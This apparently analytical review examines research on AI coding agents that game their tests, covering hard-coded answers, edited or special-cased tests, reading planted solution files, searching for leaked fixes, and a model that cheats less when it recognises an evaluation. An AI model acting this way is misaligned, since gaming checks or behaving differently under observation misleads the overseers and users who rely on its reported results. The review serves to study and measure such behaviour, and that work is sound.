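Once an agent works from a grader's results, the grader no longer measures its work independently. The hidden tests effectively become visible tests, and a high score may mean only that the agent fixed the particular cases reported to it. Measuring the effect of oracle feedback therefore requires another set of tests whose results the agent never sees.

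Suppose a database passes 60 of 100 held-out queries. A researcher splits the queries into two sets of 50, with 30 passing in each, and gives the agent results from the first set only. Afterwards, the database passes all 50 queries in the first set and 38 in the second. Its score has risen by 40 percentage points on the first set and 16 on the second. Only the 16-point rise is evidence that the database now handles such queries in general. When dividing the gap as described earlier, the researcher should therefore use the second set to measure H*, the held-out score after someone adds signal.

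In Tao and colleagues' oracle condition, the fail-to-pass tests that give the agent feedback also count towards the final score. The pass-to-pass tests offer some independent protection, but they mostly check that old behaviour still works. A repair that handles only the tested case of a bug could pass both sets of tests.

A test suite has to be large enough to split. The SQL task in SpecBench has 11 held-out queries, so splitting them would leave five or six in each set, and a researcher would have to write more.

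More tests of the same kind aren't always enough. If Ma and colleagues had kept back another 222 tests and run them against the agents' own pages, a page with its own copy of the sorting code could have passed those too. The audit caught the problem because it examined the library directly. The researchers could also have connected the libraries from the oracle runs to their own pages, as they did for the runs without the oracle. That would have scored the library itself and might have settled what GPT-5.5 could build.

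### Visible regression tests in BOBA

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes a comparison in which agents could see part of the grader. Its benchmark gives an agent a chain of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the earlier ones. To test whether agents' code is a worse base for further work than people's code, the researchers had a model carry out the next request on two versions of the same project. The model itself had completed the earlier requests in one version, and human developers had completed them in the other. Both versions passed all the tests up to that point.

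The researchers ran this comparison twice, once with the regression tests in the project's files, where the model could read and run them, and once with those tests hidden. The regression tests came from the earlier requests and checked that finished work still behaved as it should. The tests for the next request's new behaviour were hidden both times.

For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, visible regression tests raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 points, on the agent's code and the human code alike. With the tests hidden, these models already completed about 93% to 95% of the requests, so a rise of that size removes more than half of their failures. The difference between the two versions of the project did not measurably change. (Technical faults during the runs make the success rates of two other models unusable for this purpose.)

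Visible tests didn't help more on the agents' code than on the human code, as they should have if the agents' code had contained hidden faults that regression tests expose. However, there was little gap for the tests to close. With the tests hidden, Fable 5 did 2.3 points better on human code and GPT-5.6 did 0.4 points better on its own code, and neither difference is clearly different from zero.

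The cause of the 4-to-5-point rise is less certain. The visible tests let the model notice when it had broken something, but they also showed names and conventions that the next request's hidden tests assume. A request also counted as complete only if the regression tests still passed, so the model had access to part of its own grader. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Separating information from reward

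Researchers can partly separate the information in a test result from the incentive to act on it by varying what they add to the ordinary setup.

| What the researcher adds | Information about what is missing | Reward for fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that states the requirement | Yes | None from a test |
| Only the number of hidden tests passed | Very little | Yes |
| The names or output of failing tests | Yes | Yes |

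For the SQL database, the sentence might be "GROUP BY must accept columns from any joined table". If the agent then builds this behaviour without a test, it had the ability and didn't need a score to act. SpecBench's specification already requires such combinations, so the sentence would only repeat it, and an improvement would suggest that the agent had overlooked the requirement or hadn't thought it important. The separation isn't perfect, because training rewards models for following instructions, so an explicit instruction is also an incentive.

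A bare score can also reveal too much if the agent can request it often enough. With 11 hidden queries, the agent could change one feature at a time and see whether the score changes. Ma and colleagues propose experiments that return only counts, limit how often the agent can request results, or give a single verdict at the end. A single verdict leaks the least, but it can affect the agent's work only if the agent gets another attempt.

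*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes close to this design. The researchers took requests that an agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. They told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the work. In another condition, they also named the failing tests.

| Share of failed requests repaired | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, one round | 30.0% | 29.5% |
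| Message with test names, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Bare message, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |

From the bare message, the agent learns only that its work is wrong and needs fixing, with no detail about the requirement beyond what was already in its specification. It repaired about 30% of failures with this message alone, so in those cases it had both the ability and the information it needed. When the tests were named, it repaired about 17 more failures in every hundred in the same single round, which suggests that it could fix these too but needed help finding the fault.

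More than 40% of the failures remained after eight bare messages. Some may be too difficult for the agents to fix, but others may come from unclear specifications. Several rounds with test names might also have fixed more of the failures, but the study reports only one such round.

The next request in the chain checks these repairs partly independently, because the feedback did not include its new tests. Across five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repair and 23% to 31% of the time when the fault remained. The repaired code therefore seems sound, although easier requests may follow the faults that agents manage to repair, and only about 29% of requests use a function or module introduced by the request just before them.

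The researchers also sent the bare message at random to agents whose work was correct. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra nearly always changed something in response, but about 98% of the submissions still passed. A false verdict without details did much less damage per round than Qwen's results with wrong tests might suggest. Wrong tests are probably more harmful because they give the agent a specific wrong target, though the two studies used different agents and tasks.

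Changing the instructions is another way to vary the incentive while the test results stay the same. Ma and colleagues' study tried this with the warning. Claude's pages took all 12 audited functions from the library with the warning, compared with 8 of 12 without it. In the two GPT-5.5 runs that had the warning and used the tests, the pages took 2 of 8 functions from the library, compared with 2 of 12 without the warning. The warning may have helped Claude, but each condition had only three runs, and the researchers changed several other instructions at the same time.

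A search loop like SpecBench's could more cleanly separate the effect of selecting better drafts from the effect of giving the agent new information. The loop would rank drafts by their scores on a set of composition tests without showing the agent the tests or the scores. Any improvement on a second, held-out set of tests would then come almost entirely from selection, because the agent would get almost no new information.

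## Impossible tasks and closed shortcuts

Extra tests and oracle feedback change what an agent learns about its failures, but researchers can also change which ways of passing are available. One design makes honest success impossible, so any program that passes must have gamed the tests. Another keeps the task feasible but closes the shortcut, so a pass shows that the agent could do the work.

Suppose a query to the SQL database should return only departments with more than ten employees, but a researcher changes its visible test to expect a department of five as well. No database that follows the specification can pass that test. Now suppose instead that an agent passes the visible queries by storing their expected results. The researcher can close this shortcut by generating new tables each time the tests run, so that the database has to compute its answers.

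### The four outcomes of a paired test

Closing a shortcut is most informative when the same agent also attempts the task with the shortcut open. Each pair of attempts has four possible outcomes.

| | Games the tests when the shortcut is open | Doesn't game them when the shortcut is open |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task when the shortcut is closed | The agent had the ability, but the tests accepted less. This supports missing signal. | The agent can do the work and does it without being forced to. |
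| Fails the task when the shortcut is closed | The agent may have gamed the tests because it couldn't do the work. This fits difficulty. | The agent fails honestly. Difficulty is likely, but it didn't lead to gaming. |

As with oracle feedback, success is stronger evidence than failure. Here, this is partly because closing the shortcut can also remove information an honest programmer would have used.

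A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, because agents vary from run to run. An agent that solves the closed task half the time and games the open one half the time could land in any of the four cells. With many runs, we can bound how often an agent games a task it would otherwise have solved. Suppose it games the tests in 80% of open runs and solves the task in 70% of closed runs. If each run has a definite outcome under each condition, the two overlap in at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50% of runs and at most 70%.

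### How ImpossibleBench makes tasks impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass. It uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and Claude Sonnet 4 altered their tests in two ways. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test expects a different result for the same input.

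To check the altered SWE-bench tests, the researchers ran them on the original fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The researchers also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in their setup, which left 349 tasks in each version. They did not check the contest problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

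The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

The 76% may include passes that broke no stated requirement. The check shows that an altered test contradicts the original fix, but not that it contradicts the task description. For example, the description of the date widget task from SWE-bench Verified never mentions the "0-0-0" that the original test expects. If the altered test expected some other string, an agent could return it without violating the description. The conflicting version avoids this problem because no ordinary program can return two different values for the same input. Passes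 of this kind may explain part of the 22-point difference between the versions, although a single wrong value is also easier to special-case.

A pass isn't always evidence that the agent knew it was breaking the specification, either. In one task, the agent had to stop the Django web framework from using two outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave it priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up the excuse or misunderstood the task.

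### Instructions and exits

The conflicting contest problems can't be solved honestly under any prompt, so differences in cheating between prompts can't come from difficulty. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests. It cheated 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to look for flawed tests and, if it found one, to stop and explain the problem instead of writing code to get around it. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance.

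Dropping the request to pass all the tests had little effect, as GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strict prompt was also less effective on o3, which cheated 33% of the time under it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, replacing a looser prompt with a strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The fall from 92% to 1% shows that an instruction can have a large effect, but that result comes from short, single-file problems, and the effect was much smaller in large projects.

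Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human made a bigger difference there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on the original tasks. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' option to "bail out" had a similar effect on reasoning tasks.

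An exit can work without making an agent any less inclined to game the tests. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats stopping and crossing a boundary as competing outcomes, where whichever comes first ends the run. If an agent on an impossible task has a constant chance *e* of gaming the tests and a constant chance *g* of stopping at each step, the chance that it has gamed them within *K* steps is

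*e* / (*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)^*K*]

An agent with a 7.5% chance of gaming the tests at each step and no way to stop will do so in 54% of ten-step runs. If it also has a 75% chance of stopping at each step, the figure falls to 9%, even though its chance of gaming the tests at any step it reaches is the same. These numbers are chosen to match GPT-5's rates, and a real agent's chances surely change as it works. To find out whether being able to stop also changes how inclined an agent is to game the tests, researchers would need to know when each agent stopped. But as Bouke points out, ImpossibleBench doesn't count exits separately from honest failures.

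Allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. If agents mainly cheated after the tests had rejected their honest work, the rise should have been larger. However, agents could run the tests themselves before submitting, so some may already have seen their honest attempts fail.

These experiments suggest that difficulty can prompt agents to game their tests, but whether they do depends largely on their instructions and whether they have a way to exit the task. GPT-5 could not pass honestly in any of the experiments, yet its cheating rate on conflicting tasks ranged from 1% to 92%.

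Zhong and colleagues also tried closing shortcuts. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, though other ways still worked. The drop in performance with hidden tests is a problem for the paired design, because an agent that fails once its tests are hidden may have lost information it needed as well as a shortcut.

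### Why the rate doesn't carry over to feasible tasks

A cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't tell us how much of a gap on feasible tasks comes from difficulty. Suppose an agent can honestly solve a share *p* of a set of feasible tasks. It games the tests on a share *c* of the tasks it can't solve and a share *g* of those it could have solved. Then

share of tasks gamed = (1 − *p*)*c* + *pg*

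Impossible tasks can at best be used to estimate *c*, how often an agent games tasks it can't solve. An agent with *c* = 54% that can solve 90% of its tasks would game 5.4% of them if it never gamed a task it could solve. If it gamed 20% of the tasks it could solve, it would game 23.4% overall, and more than three quarters of the gamed tasks would be ones it could have solved. It could get the same ImpossibleBench score in both cases.

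Even *c* may not carry over, because an agent can recognise and report a contradictory test, whereas a task that is merely hard may give no clear sign that further effort is useless. Feature isolation, the common fault in SpecBench, can't arise from a contradiction. The separate handlers in the SQL database all answer the visible queries correctly, so the agent never has to choose between the tests and the specification.

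*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues' set of contest problems, nearly all of which have sound tests. With 100 samples on each benchmark, the models gamed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. Models that usually special-case a contradictory test therefore seldom hard-code answers when an honest solution exists. The high rates don't show that these models are more inclined to cheat than GPT-5 was, because changing the prompt alone moved GPT-5's rate by 91 points and the paper doesn't specify which prompt it used.

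### Warnings about a planted answer

Roth and colleagues built a benchmark from 89 feasible terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. They put the reference solution and hidden tests in a folder inside each agent's workspace, as if someone had left them by mistake, and installed software that records any access to the files. This method doesn't need a judge to spot gaming, but it misses any shortcut that doesn't involve the folder.

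Each of five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| | No warning | Vague warning | Warning of a leak | Told not to use solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
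| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the vague warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific warnings almost eliminated the behaviour. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to hack but doesn't know in advance which shortcuts exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files more often after the vague warning than with no warning. In one run, it considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided it was "valid problem-solving".

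The rates without a warning are harder to interpret as gaming than the rates under an explicit ban, because a note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. A user might well accept that. The wording of an explicit ban can still leave some ambiguity. In one GLM-5.2 run, the agent's reasoning included the question of whether the ban on reading the files also covered running them.

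An effective ban closes the shortcut by instruction, so this benchmark could provide a paired test. If a model used the planted files on a task without a warning, but solved the same task honestly under the ban, it already had the ability. Roth and colleagues report how often agents used the files under each set of instructions, but not how often those agents also solved the task without them. They have released all 2,225 transcripts, so other researchers could count the four outcomes. With one run for each combination of model, task and instruction, the count would be rough for any one task but useful across all 89.

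### Results from other recent models

Anthropic also tests its models on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction against hacking. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's evaluation of the older model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these hacking rates.

| | No instruction | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
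| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction cut the newer model's rate by about half in coding and by more in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. It lowered Opus 4.6's rate only slightly in coding, and in computer use that model's rate rose, as Gemini's did after the vague warning. An instruction against gaming may therefore not remove the behaviour, or even reduce it, so a researcher who wants to close a shortcut this way has to check that the agent stopped using it.

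A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes taking a task with a planted shortcut and adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The line didn't forbid anything or make the task easier. If a model recognises an impossible task as a test without being told, it could cheat less often there than in ordinary work.

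This was one environment, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier tests, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. The rest of the post gives some further reason for caution about low rates. Fable 5.2 almost never took the planted shortcut in most of the benchmark's environments, but in a separate task it exploited flaws that nobody had planted.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a broader comparison in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8% of scenarios. InternetUA (2026) reports rates of 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

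Some of these scenarios concern side effects more than tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates therefore can't be compared with those on impossible tasks, and a low rate doesn't show that a model would refuse to special-case a contradictory test. The wide spread in rates does suggest that models differ greatly in their inclination to game the same scenarios. But without results from those scenarios with the shortcuts closed, we can't tell whether the models that gamed most often were also less able to do the work.

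Some of the difference between models may come from training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on many real training environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking. The model learned to hack them, and InternetUA reports that the habit generalised to more serious misbehaviour. So an agent can start a new task already inclined to look for a shortcut. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have solved the training tasks honestly, and we would need to know that to separate the two causes there.

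### Shortcuts and harder tasks

If agents often game tests because tasks are difficult, they should take more shortcuts on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found that agents given the vague warning did use the planted files more often on harder tasks. They ranked difficulty by how long the models took to solve each task honestly under the explicit ban, and counted tasks that no model solved as hard.

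Half of the first uses came in the first quarter of the run, before most agents could have exhausted the honest options. This doesn't fit a simple pattern of trying, failing and then cheating. An agent may judge a task hard at the start, or it may find the folder while looking around its workspace. Longer tasks could give it more chances to find the folder, which may partly explain the higher rate on hard tasks.

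In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found a similar pattern when the shortcuts were closed. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 problems from large open-source projects such as Linux and FFmpeg. Gui removed later versions of the code from the workspace and blocked network access so that the models could not get the published fixes. Most of the models still searched for them. Searches were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to search on harder ones.

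Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. The reward varies little on problems that a model always fails or always solves, so the "harder" problems here are those that the models sometimes solve. Agents searched most on these problems, which means that ability alone doesn't rule out an attempt at a shortcut. The result doesn't show that agents search most when a task is beyond them. With only 20 problems, the pattern is also loose.

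In one of Gui's runs, an agent remembered that a published fix existed for a fault in FFmpeg and tried to retrieve it. Every attempt failed, and losing this shortcut pushed the agent to work out its own fix from the code. Gui's findings concern the searches, so we don't know whether the fix was correct.

Difficulty wasn't enough to make every model search. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same problems with the same tools and instructions, and Gui recorded only one possible case of searching, which he considers ordinary engineering. He attributes the other models' searching to training environments that leaked the answers. Anthropic's experiment makes this plausible, but Gui's study didn't vary the training.

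In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on tasks whose original versions were harder, although they had expected more. I think most of this apparent conflict arises because the studies count different things. Roth and colleagues count access to an answer and Gui counts searches for one, whether or not the agent ends up with a working program. ImpossibleBench counts only runs that pass the tests. An agent that special-cases one altered test still has to pass all the others, which usually requires most of the original fix. On a hard task, it may try to cheat but fail the other tests, and ImpossibleBench then records no cheating. For the same reason, the higher cheating rates of stronger models on ImpossibleBench may partly reflect their coding skill.

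Incidents outside these benchmarks also suggest a link with difficulty. Bouke calculates from developers' published figures that out-of-scope coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks that were never solved as on solved ones. However, agents probably spent longer on the unsolved tasks, which would have given them more opportunities to coordinate.

### Closing a shortcut in a Quran-recitation task

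In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) come closest to a paired test on a real product. Their app, which helps people memorise the Quran, needs a program that takes a noisy automatic transcript, identifies the verses recited, divides the transcript between them, and rejects speech that isn't recitation. The score adds up the errors on these three jobs, so lower is better. A program that does nothing scores 2.0.

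Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each made three runs. In each round, the agent changed the program, measured its score and kept the change if the score improved. A run lasted up to 30 rounds or an hour. In the first study, the agents could measure their programs on all 258 recordings, and each failure report included the correct verse numbers.

Codex reached an average error of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude. But its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and Claude's contained none. One of Codex's programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. After 13 rounds, about where Claude stopped, Codex had an error of between 0.026 and 0.044. Most of its remaining advantage came later, as it turned leftover failures into special cases, which the instructions didn't forbid.

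The researchers then made four changes for a second study:

- They set aside 107 recordings for a held-out test and let the agents work on the other 151.
- They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the held-out test and warned them that memorised answers would not transfer.
- They isolated each run, so an agent could not read work from earlier or parallel runs.

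Codex's final programs now contained no hard-coded verse numbers. On the held-out recordings, their average error in identifying verses and dividing transcripts was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. Codex's general code was at least as good as Claude's, although the researchers had expected Codex's work to transfer badly. Codex did worse on the full score, 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its runs accepted a recording that wasn't recitation. The held-out set has only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the run's score.

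Under the paired test, Codex gamed the score when the shortcut was open and did good general work when it was closed, so it could clearly build most of what the app needed. But it may not have been able to handle the recordings it had memorised. Its general code got most of them wrong, and some errors of this kind remained in the second study. Difficulty may well have prompted Codex to memorise these recordings. Scoring the second study's programs on the recordings that Codex memorised in the first would help to show whether it did.

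The gap between visible and held-out error also remained in the second study. Two of the three Codex runs reached a visible error of about 0.008, almost as low as in the first study, but their held-out errors were 0.087 and 0.079. Codex had still tuned its code closely to the recordings it could see, though without writing the answers into it. This looks more like ordinary overfitting, and Askarbekuly and colleagues found no sign that it made the general code worse.

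We can't tell which change stopped the memorising. The reports no longer included the correct verse numbers, so Codex lost its ready supply of answers to copy. The warning may have persuaded it not to copy answers even if it could. Setting recordings aside could have affected the agents because they knew about it, and it also left them fewer recordings to work on. Isolation probably mattered least, since Claude's programs contained no memorised answers for another agent to copy.

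If the warning stopped the memorisation, Codex could have memorised answers but didn't, and one paragraph of instructions would be an easy fix. If the missing verse numbers stopped it, Codex might memorise again as soon as another harness exposed the answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", which contradicts their own analysis. There, they attribute the effect to the four changes together and expect disclosure alone to account for less of it.

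A small follow-up could separate the two most likely causes. The researchers could keep the held-out set and the isolation in every run, and vary only the warning and the verse numbers in the failure reports. Testing each of the four combinations three times would take 12 Codex runs of up to an hour each. The most informative runs would include both the warning and the verse numbers. If Codex still wrote general code in those runs, the warning was enough. If it went back to memorising, the researchers had to close the shortcut to get general code.

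## Varying task size, model strength and search time

The experiments so far add tests, share the grader's results or close a shortcut. Researchers can also keep the tests the same and change how large the task is, how strong the model is, or how long the agent works.

If difficulty causes the gap between visible and hidden test scores, a stronger model, more time or a ready-made design should help the agent pass more hidden tests, and the gap should shrink. If the optimisation signal is missing, these should help less and the gap should persist. It may grow as the agent optimises harder, because the extra effort goes into whatever raises the visible score.

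These predictions partly overlap. A stronger model may implement behaviour that the visible tests don't cover because it understands the specification better, which would shrink the gap between visible and hidden pass rates even though nothing rewards that behaviour. And if difficulty causes the gap, the gap need not shrink steadily as models improve. A very weak agent might pass 20% of the visible tests and 10% of the hidden ones, a better agent 95% and 40%, and a very good one 98% and 90%. The gap would rise from 10 points to 55 and then fall to 8.

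### Larger systems have larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues compared the gap in every SpecBench run with the size of the task's reference implementation. The average gap grows with size. The 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

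The relationship is loose, with task size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues point out that some small tasks involve awkward interactions between features, while some large ones divide neatly into modules.

They argue that the trend is "driven less by isolated implementation difficulty" than by the number of ways features can interact. That number grows much faster than the number of visible tests, so more of the system goes unchecked. The benchmark's make-up supports the point about tests.

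| Size of task | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

But the agent also has to get every untested interaction right, so the same growth makes the work harder. Larger tasks differ in other ways too. They have almost the same time limit per search step as smaller ones. Most small tasks are in Python, while every task of 25,000 lines or more is in C or Go, and C requires programmers to manage memory themselves. The larger tasks also include the smallest held-out suites, such as the SQL database's 11 queries. Chance alone would spread the gaps on those tasks more widely and push up the 90th percentile.

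Studies of agents that write whole repositories also suggest that larger tasks are harder. *Repo0* (2026) describes a system that builds a repository from an evolving design and writes the parts in order of their dependencies. Without that ordering, its pass rate on the statistics library statsmodels fell by 30 points. The ordering mattered more in more complex repositories, though the comparison covers only three repositories. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 40.2% of tests when it had only the specification and 59.4% when it could also see all the tests. The increase may partly come from names and details that the tests revealed. Missing tests can't explain the roughly 40% of tests it still failed, because it could see every test used to score it.

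We therefore can't tell from the size trend which cause matters more. A better comparison would give large tasks as many visible tests per thousand lines as small ones. The operating system kernel would need about 1,100 visible tests instead of 36, and some of them would have to combine features. If the kernel's gap then fell to that of a small task, thin testing would be the better explanation for the trend.

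### Stronger models pass more hidden tests

SpecBench's comparison of models fits the difficulty explanation better. Stronger models have smaller average gaps, although even the strongest have one. Visible scores are nearly the same for all models, so almost the whole trend comes from the held-out scores.

Zhao and colleagues rank the models by MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and call it a "coarse proxy" for capability. MMLU doesn't require a model to write code or keep a design consistent over hours of edits. When the researchers sort programs by type of fault, they divide the models into two groups using SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and the weaker group again does worse. But comparing two groups doesn't show how closely the gap follows coding ability.

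The models also ran in different tools. The open-weight models used OpenCode, while the others used Codex or Claude Code, so a weaker model's larger gap may be partly due to its tool.

The tool a model runs in could matter a good deal. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could test their work on a few development cases, and the researchers then scored the finished agents on held-out cases. On the PDF task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 out of 100 in Codex and 42.8 in OpenCode. These are single runs, and scores also varied widely when the same model and tool repeated a build. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three builds.

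### More search doesn't reliably close the gap

If agents write poor programs at first and only need time to improve them, the gap should shrink as the search continues. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step and found that it didn't reliably shrink. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The 90th percentile often rose as well.

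The search loop had no consistent effect on the gap. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under all three loops. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch, which refines a single line of attempts and keeps the best, while OpenCode had its largest under AIDE's tree search.

These results count against the idea that agents just need more steps, but the gap can grow even while the program improves. Suppose the visible score rises from 60% to 95% between two steps, and the held-out score rises from 45% to 60%. The gap grows from 15 points to 35, although the program now passes more held-out tests. An agent that fixes the easy faults first would produce this pattern under either explanation. We would need the held-out score at each step to know whether further search made the program worse, but Zhao and colleagues report only the gap.

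More search gives the agent more time to solve hard problems, but it also gives the loop more opportunities to select for the visible score. If the gap stays the same, these two effects may be cancelling out.

The team's earlier study shows a clearer trend. Three models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the kernel's speed in isolation, and the real score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

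The agents had no feedback on training speed, so this result fits the missing-signal explanation. But a faster kernel may have little effect on training. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and measurement noise could hide a gain that small. Zhao and colleagues would then count an honest improvement as reward hacking. Longer search may speed up the kernel further, but it can't save more training time than the kernel takes up. To show that the missing signal was the obstacle, they would have to reward training speed and see whether the agents improved it.

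The same study's results complicate the trend with model strength, because Claude Opus 4.5's rank depended on the type of problem. It had the highest rate of reward hacking on the kernels, at 84%, and the lowest on ten algorithm problems, at 33%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between visible and real progress when builders tried to improve working agents. Over 25 runs, the selected version gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In nine runs, the score rose on the development cases but fell on the held-out ones. Some of this comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores, because in 19 runs the winning version was ahead by at most one solved case. But in 14 runs the agents also wrote code for particular kinds of visible case.

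### Failure to build and readiness to exploit

SpecBench's results suggest that stronger models reward hack less, but other studies find that ability or training can increase reward hacking. For example, ImpossibleBench found higher cheating rates among stronger models.

Reinforcement learning seems to increase gaming especially strongly on coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that gaming rose by an average of 301% in relative terms on coding tasks and 43% on others. They suggest that the difference may arise because much of the training takes place in coding environments. More reasoning during a task had a weaker effect. All six models they tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

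*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ability and gaming can vary independently. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution, but also shortcuts such as reading a file of answers meant for the grader. The harder versions took more work to solve honestly and had tighter limits, but had the same shortcuts.

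| Model | Task success | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard tasks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mostly on worked examples. Thaman treats the difference in their results as strong evidence about the whole later stage of training, rather than about reinforcement learning alone, because other parts of that stage also differed.

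I think the apparent conflict with SpecBench largely disappears if we separate failure to build from readiness to exploit. Deliberate exploits are rare in SpecBench, so its gap mostly measures failure to build, where the program lacks required behaviour for whatever reason. Thaman's rates measure readiness to exploit, which is how inclined the agent is to take a shortcut when it finds one.

A stronger model can game its tests more often than a weak one and still have a smaller average gap. Suppose the weak model takes a shortcut in 1% of runs, with a gap of 97 points in those runs and 30 points in the rest. Its average gap is about 31 points. If the stronger model takes the same shortcut in 12% of runs but has a gap of only 10 points in the rest, its average is about 20. Its 90th percentile, however, is 97 points, against 30 for the weak model, so which model looks worse depends on the statistic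 used.

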